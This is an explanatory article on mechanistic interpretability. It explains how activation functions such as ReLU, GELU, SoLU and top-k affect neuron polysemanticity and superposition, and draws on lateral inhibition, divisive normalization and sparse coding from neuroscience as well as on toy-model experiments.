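# Activation functions designed to reduce neuron polysemanticity

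## Neurons, features and activation functions

An activation function is the nonlinear step in a layer of a neural network. It takes the values the layer has computed and sets how strongly each neuron fires. Engineers usually choose an activation function because it helps the network learn faster or predict better, but some researchers have designed activation functions to make single neurons easier to understand. Many neurons are hard to understand because they are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. For example, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

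The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues compare a trained network to a compiled program, with its weights as the code and its neurons as the variables. Understanding a line of code requires knowing what its variables stand for. Similarly, if one neuron stands for cats, cars and paws at once, a strong connection leading out of it explains very little.

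### An MLP layer, step by step

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

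This example uses a residual stream with two entries, currently (2, 1), and an MLP layer with three neurons. Real models have thousands of each, but the arithmetic is the same.

1. The layer multiplies the input by each neuron's input weights and adds a constant, the bias. Neuron 1 has weights (1, −1) and bias 0, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Neuron 2 has weights (−1, 1) and bias 0, which gives −1. Neuron 3 has weights (1, 1) and bias −1, which gives 2. These three numbers are the pre-activations.
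2. The activation function turns each pre-activation into an activation. The simplest common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so (1, −1, 2) becomes (1, 0, 2).
3. Each neuron multiplies its activation by its output weights, and the layer sums the results. With output weights (0.5, 0), (0, 3) and (−1, 0.5), the sum is 1·(0.5, 0) + 0·(0, 3) + 2·(−1, 0.5) = (−1.5, 1).
4. The layer adds this to the residual stream, which becomes (0.5, 2).

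The new value of the residual stream is h + W_out σ(W_in γ(h) + b_in) + b_out, where h is the current value, σ is the activation function and γ is a normalization step. The example leaves out γ and the output bias b_out. Without σ, the two matrices could be multiplied into a single matrix, and the three neurons could compute only a linear map from input to output.

Here, "neuron" means one of the three numbers after step 2. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the term in the same way and do not apply it to the entries of the residual stream.

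### ReLU, GELU and Swish

Three activation functions recur throughout the literature.

| Function | Formula | Value at −1 | Value at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | −0.159 | 0.841 |
| Swish (with β = 1) | x·sigmoid(x) = x / (1 + e^−x) | −0.269 | 0.731 |

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived the formula by imagining a random switch that keeps x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise replaces it with zero. GELU is the average result. They also gave the approximation x·sigmoid(1.702x). The general form of Swish is x·sigmoid(βx), so GELU is very nearly a Swish with a steeper sigmoid (β = 1.702 rather than 1). As β grows, the curve approaches ReLU. They argued for GELU on the basis of accuracy, and interpretability played no part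 in the design. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, for instance, GELU had a median error of 7.89%, against 8.16% for ReLU.

The difference between ReLU and GELU that matters most for interpreting neurons is how they treat negative inputs. If GELU replaces ReLU in the example, the activations become roughly (0.84, −0.16, 1.95). Neuron 2, whose activation was zero under ReLU, now lowers the second entry of the residual stream by 0.48 because its output weights are large. The final result is (0.47, 1.50) instead of (0.5, 2). An explanation of this layer that listed only its strongly active neurons would miss a good part of what it did. Many newer language models use gated functions such as SwiGLU, in which a neuron's value is the product of two values computed from the input with different weights.

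### Features, and neurons that respond to several of them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is German". This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three more precise ones. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which admits arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network might learn before people do. They lean towards the third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, though they concede that this is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues use the second definition, as do most experiments on neurons in practice, because a person or a language model has to put the feature into words.

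Polysemanticity is also loosely defined, because a neuron counts as polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, and somebody has to judge what is unrelated. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examine neurons that fire for "bank" in the sense of both a lender and a riverside. Standard metrics count these as two concepts, but the neuron may simply detect the word. Across models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found more overlap between uses of the same word with different meanings than between different words with the same meaning. Some measured polysemanticity is therefore probably an artefact of how the experimenter chose the list of concepts.

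*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces polysemanticity in the machine-learning literature to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons in vision models, and notes that neuroscientists usually call the equivalent in brains mixed selectivity.

### Why a neuron is a special direction

If only linear steps follow a layer, its features need not line up with its neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "German text" and "recipe". When each feature has its own neuron, German text gives (1, 0), a recipe gives (0, 1) and a German recipe gives (1, 1). Rotating these activations by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), so both neurons now respond to both features. The rotation loses no information, because the next matrix can undo it.

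ReLU changes this by setting negative entries to zero. A recipe signal of strength 2, which was (−1.41, 1.41), becomes (0, 1.41). This is also the vector for a German recipe, so no later layer can distinguish the two. In the tidy arrangement they remain (0, 2) and (1, 1). A function that acts on each coordinate separately therefore makes the coordinate axes different from all other directions. Researchers say that a layer with such a function has a privileged basis.

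The residual stream has no activation function applied to its coordinates, so one could rotate the whole stream and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that takes input from it without changing the model's outputs. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate is monosemantic, though Gurnee and colleagues allow that quirks of the optimizer may cause some alignment between features and coordinates.

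In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the activation function causes the alignment. Bird trained small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on images, using activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of along the neurons. One model had 24 neurons, and Bird applied the function tanh along 48 chosen directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions or their opposites, not around the neuron axes. The layer under study had no activation function immediately before it, so the clustering came from the learned weights and was not a by-product of clipping. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from small networks, and clustering around an axis does not show that the axis stands for one human concept.

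*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that trained networks are not invariant to rotation, so neuron directions do matter, but that networks trained from different random starting points learn different sets of neurons. A privileged basis therefore does not seem to fully determine which neurons a network learns.

The incentive to align features with neurons can be weak, as the German recipe shows. The rotated arrangement causes problems mainly when both features are present. If German recipes are very rare in the training data, the two arrangements predict almost equally well, so training only slightly favors the aligned one. An elementwise activation function therefore makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

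### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about one neuron, whereas superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* complains that researchers and grantmakers often confuse the two.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate superposition with a small example. Two on-or-off features are stored in a single number by adding 1 for the first and subtracting 1 for the second. One ReLU recovers the first feature from the positive part, and another recovers the second from the negative part. The scheme fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is on independently with probability p, the ReLUs recover a share of each feature's variance equal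 to 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% when p is 1%. The best purely linear readout recovers at most half. Sparse features, which are rarely present, can therefore share a number with little loss, provided that a nonlinearity can filter out the interference. Elhage and colleagues' toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data, learned arrangements of this kind without being designed to.

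If an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons, then by the pigeonhole principle at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). The layer's other neurons may still be monosemantic. Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons, but only where there are no neurons in the strict sense, as in word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at a model's input) or the residual stream.

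Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. The rotated layer above has two polysemantic neurons but only two features, at right angles to each other, so nothing is in superposition. Chance can also make neurons polysemantic without superposition. Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random initial weights may make one neuron the best early match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both links. *Incidental polysemanticity* estimates how often this happens. With n features and m neurons, any given pair of features has a 1-in-m chance of starting on the same neuron, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred features and a thousand neurons therefore produce about five collisions, even though there are ten neurons for every feature, and a constant fraction of the collisions survive training. The experiments used inputs with only one feature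 at a time, which removes most of the penalty for sharing a neuron, so the rate in real networks could be much lower.

A neuron may also mix properties because the computation requires it. A small network can multiply x by y by squaring x + y and x − y and taking a quarter of the difference. Its neurons then fire when some combination of x and y is large, so they look polysemantic to anyone testing x and y separately. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also reports polysemantic neurons in a trained network with fewer features than neurons. Its explanation is that features share neurons in far more of the possible solutions than not, so training is more likely to find a solution where they do.

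According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from each cause. This is a serious gap for anyone designing an activation function. If neurons are polysemantic because the model needs room for more features, forcing those features into separate neurons should make the model worse, but if the cause is chance or rotation, a better design might separate them without making the model worse.

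### What a designer can change

One option is to suppress small values more sharply. A feature that drives one neuron at strength 1 produces a vector of the same length as a feature that drives four neurons at 0.5 each. If the activation function squares positive values, the first vector keeps its length of 1, while the second becomes four entries of 0.25 and its length falls to 0.5. This difference can push training to concentrate features on single neurons.

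Another design choice is whether neurons compete. Under ReLU, GELU or Swish, a neuron's activation depends only on its own pre-activation. A designer can make it depend on the other neurons in the layer too, so that a strongly driven neuron suppresses the rest. SoLU, the softmax linear unit, does this smoothly. A top-k activation goes further, keeping only the k largest values and setting the rest to exactly zero. Producing exact zeros is a separate design choice, whereas GELU and Swish leave small nonzero values like those that altered the numerical example.

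The designer can also add neurons. No activation function can give every feature its own neuron when there are fewer neurons than features, and by the collision argument even moderately more neurons than features may not be enough. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Kong and colleagues split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. On logical tasks, the networks became less polysemantic and more accurate. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, which suggests that having more neurons helped more than carefully assigning features to them.

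All of this requires training a new model. The main alternative is to decompose the activations of a model that has already been trained. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature, even where no neuron does. A transcoder is a separate sparse network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to imitate that layer's output. It therefore provides a more readable substitute for the layer's calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes a vector.

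These tools have the large practical advantage of working on existing models. But *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that sparse autoencoders disentangle a representation without removing superposition from the model itself. Researchers therefore study an approximation, which can be misleading. Shi and colleagues list cases in which a sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several. They also cite a more troubling 2026 result: sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A monosemantic neuron is part of the model's own calculation, so reading it involves no reconstruction error. Elhage and colleagues gave a simpler reason for changing the model, which was their intuition that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than untangling it later. They also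 said that interpretability regardless of performance is uninteresting, since one could always replace the network with a linear regression. A fair comparison therefore needs a loss-matched baseline, an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

### Three tests of a neuron

Researchers mostly use three tests to decide whether a neuron is interpretable, and the tests can give conflicting results. Suppose German text and recipes each make up 1% of tokens and never occur together. A neuron that fires at strength 10 on German text, at strength 2 on recipes, and stays at zero otherwise is polysemantic by construction.

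The quickest test is to have a person read the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly and judge whether one idea explains them. In Elhage and colleagues' version, the rater spent one to two minutes on a set of passages, typically 20, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. The imaginary neuron passes easily because its strongest examples are all German. Raters can also see false patterns. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions looked coherent about as often as those for real neurons.

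The second test produces an automated interpretability score. A language model writes a description of the neuron from examples. A model that has only the description then predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The score covers the whole range of activations, and ordinary neurons do badly on it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a result in which GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. However, large activations dominate a correlation, so the description "German text" scores 0.98 for the imaginary neuron even though it does not mention recipes.

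The third test is classification. A judge, human or machine, receives the description and a set of held-out passages, and must identify which ones activate the neuron. Precision is the share of the judge's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the activating passages that the judge finds. If the set contains 25 German passages and 25 recipes that activate the neuron, and 50 passages that don't, the description "German text" gives perfect precision but only 50% recall, and the low recall reveals the second feature. But if the experimenter takes the activating passages only from the neuron's strongest responses, this excludes the recipes and the neuron scores perfectly again.

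## Lateral inhibition, divisive normalization and winner-take-all in brains and early networks

The idea that neurons in the same layer should compete comes from physiology. Neuroscientists had measured this competition in an animal's eye by the 1950s, and machine-learning researchers borrowed several versions of it before anyone hoped it would make neurons easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues list lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, among the properties that might reduce polysemanticity.

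### Inhibition in the horseshoe crab's eye

In the horseshoe crab's compound eyes, a cluster of light-sensitive cells behind each facet sends impulses down its own nerve fibre. An experimenter can split the optic nerve until only one active fibre remains. Hartline (1967), in *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, recalls assuming at first that these receptors worked independently. But stray light in the laboratory often slowed the firing of the receptor under study, because the light fell more directly on its neighbours.

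Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff (1956), in *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus*, worked out the main properties of this inhibition. It grows with the brightness and area of the light on neighbouring receptors, weakens with distance, and disappears when the experimenter cuts the receptor's lateral connections. The inhibition is roughly subtractive, because a given light on the neighbours lowered the receptor's firing rate by about the same amount whether the receptor itself was strongly or weakly excited.

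Hartline's lecture gives figures for one pair. Receptor A fired 53 impulses in 1.5 seconds when lit alone, and receptor B fired 46. When both were lit, A fired 43 and B fired 35. Each lost about ten impulses, so the ratio between them rose from 1.15 to 1.23, which is a small gain in contrast. For any number of receptors, the equation is

r_p = e_p − Σ_j K_pj (r_j − r⁰_pj)

Here e_p is the rate at which receptor p fires alone and r_p is its rate when others are active. K_pj is the strength with which receptor j inhibits it, and r⁰_pj is the firing rate below which receptor j has no effect on it. The inhibition depends on the neighbours' firing rates, not on the light that reaches them, so anything that lowers B's rate also reduces the inhibition of A.

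For this pair, K is roughly 0.3 if one ignores the threshold. If K were 0.9 in both directions, A would fire its full 53 impulses and B would fire none, because 46 − 0.9·53 is negative. Strong enough subtractive inhibition therefore produces winner-take-all, where the most excited unit silences the others.

Mild lateral inhibition sharpens edges in the eye. Ratliff and Hartline moved a pattern that faded gradually from bright to dim across the eye while recording from one receptor. When they masked every other receptor, the recorded receptor's firing closely followed the light. Without the mask, its firing showed an extra peak and an extra dip at the ends of the gradient, where people looking at the same pattern see illusory bright and dark bands.

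A receptor's position behind its facet determines what it responds to, and inhibition only changes how strongly it fires. The crab's eye is therefore good evidence for lateral inhibition but provides no evidence about polysemanticity, which concerns neurons that learn what to respond to.

### Dividing by the activity of the neighbours

Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. The standard model of the simplest ones was a weighted sum of the input with negative values cut off, much like a ReLU neuron. This model fails in two well-known cases. A cell's response levels off as the contrast of the stripes increases, even when the stripes are at an angle that drives it only weakly. Stripes at right angles to the preferred ones also suppress the response, although they have no effect alone. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat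 striate cortex*, accounted for more of the data with a model in which cells inhibit one another, so that their responses are adjusted for the overall contrast. Apart from an overall scale, the formula is

R_j = D_j^n / (c^n + Σ_k D_k^n)

D_j is the drive to neuron j, which corresponds to a pre-activation with negative values set to zero. The sum runs over a pool of neurons that normally includes neuron j, the exponent n amplifies differences between drives, and c is a constant. In V1, fitted values of n average about 2, and *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* (2025) puts c at about 0.1 for drives between 0 and 1.

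Take three neurons that prefer vertical, diagonal and horizontal stripes, and show them an image of mostly vertical stripes.

| | Vertical | Diagonal | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Drive squared | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Response with n = 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Response with n = 2, all drives halved | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Response with n = 8 | 0.996 | 0.004 | about 0 |

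With n = 2, the denominator is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. The vertical neuron's lead over the diagonal one grows from 2:1 to 4:1, and halving the contrast hardly changes the responses. Competition reduces the horizontal neuron's response the most, from 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5 when it is driven alone to 0.01 when the other two are also active. Raising n to 8 leaves a single winner. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (2022) uses the exponent in this way to move a model between ordinary normalization and winner-take-all.

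Softmax, which turns a list of numbers x into e^(x_j) / Σ_k e^(x_k), is the formula above with D_j = e^(x_j), n = 1 and c = 0. If each x_j is twice the logarithm of a drive in the table, softmax gives 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, almost exactly the responses for n = 2. Because softmax lacks the constant c, its values always add up to one, whereas normalized responses fall towards zero when all drives are small compared with c. SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax value, which brings this kind of competition into an MLP layer.

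*Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* (2025) lists applications of the normalization model far beyond V1, to smell, hearing, touch, attention, working memory and decision-making. It also stresses that the formula describes responses and not a particular circuit. The experiments it cites suggest that normalization comes from changes in how strongly neurons amplify one another through feedback. "Inhibition" may therefore be a misleading word for what happens in the cortex, even where the formula fits well.

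The paper's proposed benefits include coping with a wide range of inputs, keeping the network stable and reducing redundancy between neurons, but not giving each neuron one meaning. The nearest thing to evidence on that point is a simulation in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (2021). Model cells learned a variety of preferences when their responses were normalized, because competition discouraged them from firing together. Without normalization, they tended to learn similar preferences. Competition during learning can therefore change what neurons respond to, though neurons with different preferences may still each respond to several things.

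### Sparse coding of natural images

A second line of work started from the goal of sparse activity and asked what units would result. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that any natural image can be described with a few elements from a large set. Their model writes an image patch I as a weighted sum of templates φ_i with coefficients a_i. Leaving out a scaling constant, it looks for templates and coefficients that minimize

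E = Σ_pixels (I − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ_i S(a_i)

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the patch, and the second penalizes activity spread over many units. They tried several functions for S, including the absolute value |a| and log(1 + a²), with similar results. Under |a|, the penalty is 1 for the activity (1, 0) and about 1.4 for (0.71, 0.71), a vector of about the same length. Learning alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch with the templates held fixed and adjusting the templates to reduce the average remaining error.

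Olshausen and Field trained 192 templates on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the templates were short striped patterns, each with its own position, angle and scale. They resembled Gabor filters, which are stripes that fade out away from a centre, and the patterns that drive simple cells in V1. The match to V1 was approximate. The learned patterns averaged 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 for real cells, and the model did not account for cells that respond to a direction of motion or for the more complex cells at later stages.

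Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, instead produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most resembled no known cell. This suggests that sparsity was important, although principal components must also be at right angles to one another, and the templates need not be. In a more direct test on artificial images, each built from a few known components, the algorithm recovered the components even when they overlapped. So if each piece of data consists of a few parts, a sparse code may find those parts. This is a better reason to expect readable units than a resemblance to the brain.

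Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more units than the input has effective dimensions. The units' templates have to overlap, so many different codes describe the same image, and the sparsity penalty selects among them. Sparse autoencoders inherited this arrangement, which is the reverse of an MLP layer in superposition, which has fewer neurons than features.

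### Computing a sparse code through inhibition

Finding the best coefficients for an image is an optimization problem, and it was unclear how neurons might solve it. Rozell, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits*, proposed a network in which inhibition does the work, the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal value u_i, and its output a_i is whatever part of u_i exceeds a threshold λ. The internal values drift until they satisfy

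u_i = b_i − Σ_(j≠i) G_ij a_j

where b_i measures how well template i matches the image and G_ij measures how much templates i and j overlap. With this threshold rule, the network settles on coefficients that minimize half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total activity.

Suppose two templates of length 1 have an overlap of 0.6, the threshold is 0.1, and the image is exactly template 1. The matches are 1 and 0.6, so without inhibition the outputs would be 0.9 and 0.5, and unit 2 would fire quite strongly for template 1. With inhibition, unit 1 still outputs 0.9, but unit 2's internal value drops to 0.6 − 0.6·0.9 = 0.06. This is below the threshold, so unit 2 outputs 0.

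This is the most appealing form of competition for anyone who wants monosemantic neurons, because it removes a response that another unit already accounts for. Units inhibit each other only if their templates overlap, so a unit for German text and a unit for recipes could both fire fully on a German recipe. Softmax and top-k activations make every neuron in the layer compete with every other, whether or not they represent similar things. However, selective inhibition requires a table of overlaps and many steps to settle, while softmax needs one pass.

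Neuroscientists usually justified sparse coding by its biological plausibility or its fit to natural images. Elhage and colleagues suspect that much of its popularity came from how interpretable the learned features were. People can see what a Gabor filter detects partly because it is a template made of pixels and can be displayed as a picture, which isn't possible for a neuron halfway through a language model.

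Networks can also learn readable units without an explicit rule for competition. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) trained ReLU networks to remove noise from small photographs. Adding noise during training was enough to make their activity sparse, because a neuron whose total input stays well below zero most of the time passes on less noise. At higher noise levels, the networks learned Gabor filters as well as centre-surround units, which compare a spot with the area around it.

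### Competition in artificial networks before interpretability

Three designs from 2012 and 2013 made units in trained networks compete. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) used local response normalization in the image classifier AlexNet. *Compete to Compute* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2013) divided a layer into small blocks and kept only the largest value in each block, a rule called local winner-take-all. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) kept the k largest values in the whole hidden layer. The table applies each rule to the values (4, 3, 1, 2).

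| Design | Selection rule | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local response normalization | Divide each value by (2 + 0.0001 × sum of squares over five adjacent channels)^0.75 | (2.38, 1.78, 0.59, 1.19) | More accurate image classification |
| Local winner-take-all, blocks of two | Keep the larger value in each block, set the other to zero | (4, 0, 0, 2) | Accuracy, and less forgetting of earlier tasks |
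| k-sparse autoencoder, k = 2 | Keep the two largest values, set the rest to zero | (4, 3, 0, 0) | Features for a later classifier |

AlexNet's version is divisive normalization with different constants, and Krizhevsky and colleagues compared it to lateral inhibition in real neurons. When values are as small as these, the 2 in the denominator is much larger than the sum-of-squares term, so every value shrinks by about the same factor and there is barely any competition. It lowered AlexNet's error by 1.4 percentage points when only the network's first guess counted. Simonyan and Zisserman then found no benefit from it in their own networks (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014), and designers largely dropped it.

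Local winner-take-all has a different weakness as a way to get sparsity. With blocks of two, half of the units in the layer pass on their values for every input, and in the example the 2 is kept while the larger 3 is set to zero. Srivastava and colleagues were mainly interested in the method because different inputs use different subsets of units, so training on a new task disturbs fewer of the weights that an old task relies on.

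The k-sparse autoencoder keeps exactly k hidden units active, and Makhzani and Frey showed that the choice of k affects what the units learn. With 1,000 hidden units trained on images of handwritten digits, k = 70 produced small fragments of strokes and k = 10 produced features close to whole digits. Both sets of features are interpretable, and the k-sparse rule doesn't determine which is the right description of a digit.

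More than a decade later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used the top-k rule for interpretability in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They applied it in autoencoders for language models, including one with 16 million units trained on activations from GPT-4. The usual alternative, a penalty on total activity, also shrinks activations that should stay large. Gao and colleagues tested simple explanations of units, written as short token patterns. For autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity, explanations of top-k units had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU units, with slightly lower precision. They attribute this difference to top-k removing small, spurious activations.

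Gao and colleagues also ran into two problems that matter for any layer with hard competition. The first is that a unit that never wins receives no training signal. In their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of units stopped firing. Better initialization and an extra training term for dead units reduced this to 7% in the largest autoencoder. The second, more fundamental problem is that an autoencoder can be as sparse as possible without learning any structure. An infinitely wide autoencoder that allows only one active unit could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each possible input its own unit.

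### Mixed selectivity and the limits of the analogy

Recordings from animals can show that neurons compete and which formula describes the competition, but they are much weaker evidence about how competition affects what a neuron represents. Nobody can grow the same cortex with and without normalization, whereas researchers can train two language models that differ only in their activation function. Experimenters also choose the stimuli, and testing a cell only with stripes can't reveal whether it responds to anything else.

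Competition can make a single neuron harder to interpret. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* (2018) reports that cells shown two objects sometimes responded as if only one were present and sometimes gave a weighted average. Normalization explains both results. Suppose a cell fires at 60 for a face alone and at 10 for another object alone. If the neighbouring cells in the pool respond ten times more strongly to faces, the normalization formula gives about 55 for the pair, close to the response to the face. If they respond equally to both objects, it gives 35. The cell's own preferences are the same in both cases, so one cannot work out what is in the image from its firing rate without also knowing its neighbours' activity.

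The clearest objection to the analogy comes from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks*, analysed 237 neurons from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order and then report them in one of two ways. Many neurons responded to combinations of object, position in the sequence and type of task. When Rigotti and colleagues removed each neuron's average preference for one of these variables, the population still carried information about it. Researchers have applied the normalization model to working memory, so normalization and mixed selectivity may well occur in the same circuits, although the 2013 study did not test for normalization.

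Mixing can be useful because it lets later neurons compute functions that they could not compute from pure neurons alone. Let x be 1 if the monkey saw a certain object and y be 1 if the task is recall, with each 0 otherwise. A later neuron that thresholds a weighted sum of a pure x neuron and a pure y neuron cannot fire only when exactly one of them is 1. It can if it also receives input from a third neuron that fires only when both are 1, because x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one is 1 and 0 otherwise. Rigotti and colleagues found that the recorded activity had enough of these combinations to support a very large number of such readouts, and that it had fewer when the monkeys made mistakes. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that the monkeys used the mixing.

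Even so, mixed selectivity differs from polysemanticity. One could call the third neuron monosemantic, since it detects a single combination, whereas a neuron for cats and cars fires for either one alone. As with the network that multiplies x by y, testing one variable at a time would hide the difference. Penalizing every neuron that responds to more than one variable therefore risks removing conjunctions that the network needs.

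## Toy models: how the nonlinearity affects superposition

In a toy model, unlike in physiology, experimenters can train the same network with different activation functions and compare the results. They also define the features themselves, so they don't have to guess what a neuron responds to. Because the networks are tiny and the data artificial, these experiments can reveal a mechanism but can't show how common it is in language models.

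### The 2022 model and its linear version

Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network can squeeze n features into a vector with only m entries and then recover them. Their inputs are lists x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model computes

h = Wx, then x′ = f(Wᵀh + b) = f(WᵀWx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller vector h, and the model uses the same directions to reconstruct the features. Training minimizes Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. The main version uses ReLU for f, and a linear version omits f.

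In the linear version, the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_i·W_j)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features at full strength. The second penalizes interference between features whose directions overlap. With two equally important features in one dimension and weights w₁ and w₂, the formula simplifies to 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)². Its minimum is 1, which the model can reach by storing one feature and dropping the other. Sharing the dimension can at best match that, so a linear model gains nothing from superposition.

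That conclusion assumes independent features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders on twelve features whose correlations form a circle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle, much as a linear method would, and did not rely on the ReLU to remove interference. With six or more, it used pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, which need the ReLU. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension. So superposition of independent features helps only with a nonlinearity, but correlated features can share dimensions without one.

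### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the earlier example, in which two features share one number, h, with weights +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The two outputs are f(h) and f(−h). If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the inputs to f are 1 and −1, and the correct output is (1, 0).

| f | Output for the active feature | Output for the absent feature | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
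| None (linear) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.05 |
| Square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cube | 1 | −1 | 1 |

ReLU removes the false signal from the absent feature's output. GELU leaves −0.16, and scaling up the weights until the active feature's output reaches 1 only brings this to −0.14. GELU also separates weak signals poorly because its curve is almost straight near zero. A feature at strength 0.2 gives an output of 0.12 for itself and −0.08 for the absent feature. Squaring doesn't work here because it discards the sign, which makes the absent feature look fully present.

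Power activations do better when feature directions overlap only partly. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. An active feature of strength 1 then adds −0.5 to each of the others. ReLU turns this into 0, GELU into −0.15, squaring into 0.25 and cubing into −0.125. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses the toy model with f replaced by an odd power and with features that can be positive or negative. Odd powers preserve the sign, which such features need, and shrink weak interference more than strong signals.

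When both features are 1, they cancel, and the total squared error under ReLU is 2. If each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability p independently of the other, the average error is 2p². Storing one feature and predicting zero for the other gives an average error of p. At p = 1%, the average error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a factor of fifty.

Shi and colleagues put the break-even point for this comparison at p = 1/2, but a stronger baseline lowers it. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a model without superposition uses its biases to output a constant for each feature it drops. For on-off features, the best constant is p, which lowers the error to p(1 − p), so the shared code has lower error only when p is below 1/3. Most features that interest interpretability researchers are far rarer than that.

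### What training chooses

In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, how a ReLU model arranged features depended on how sparse they were. Given five features and two dimensions, a model stored only the two most important features when the features were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. The linear model stored only the most important features that could fit at right angles to each other, regardless of sparsity.

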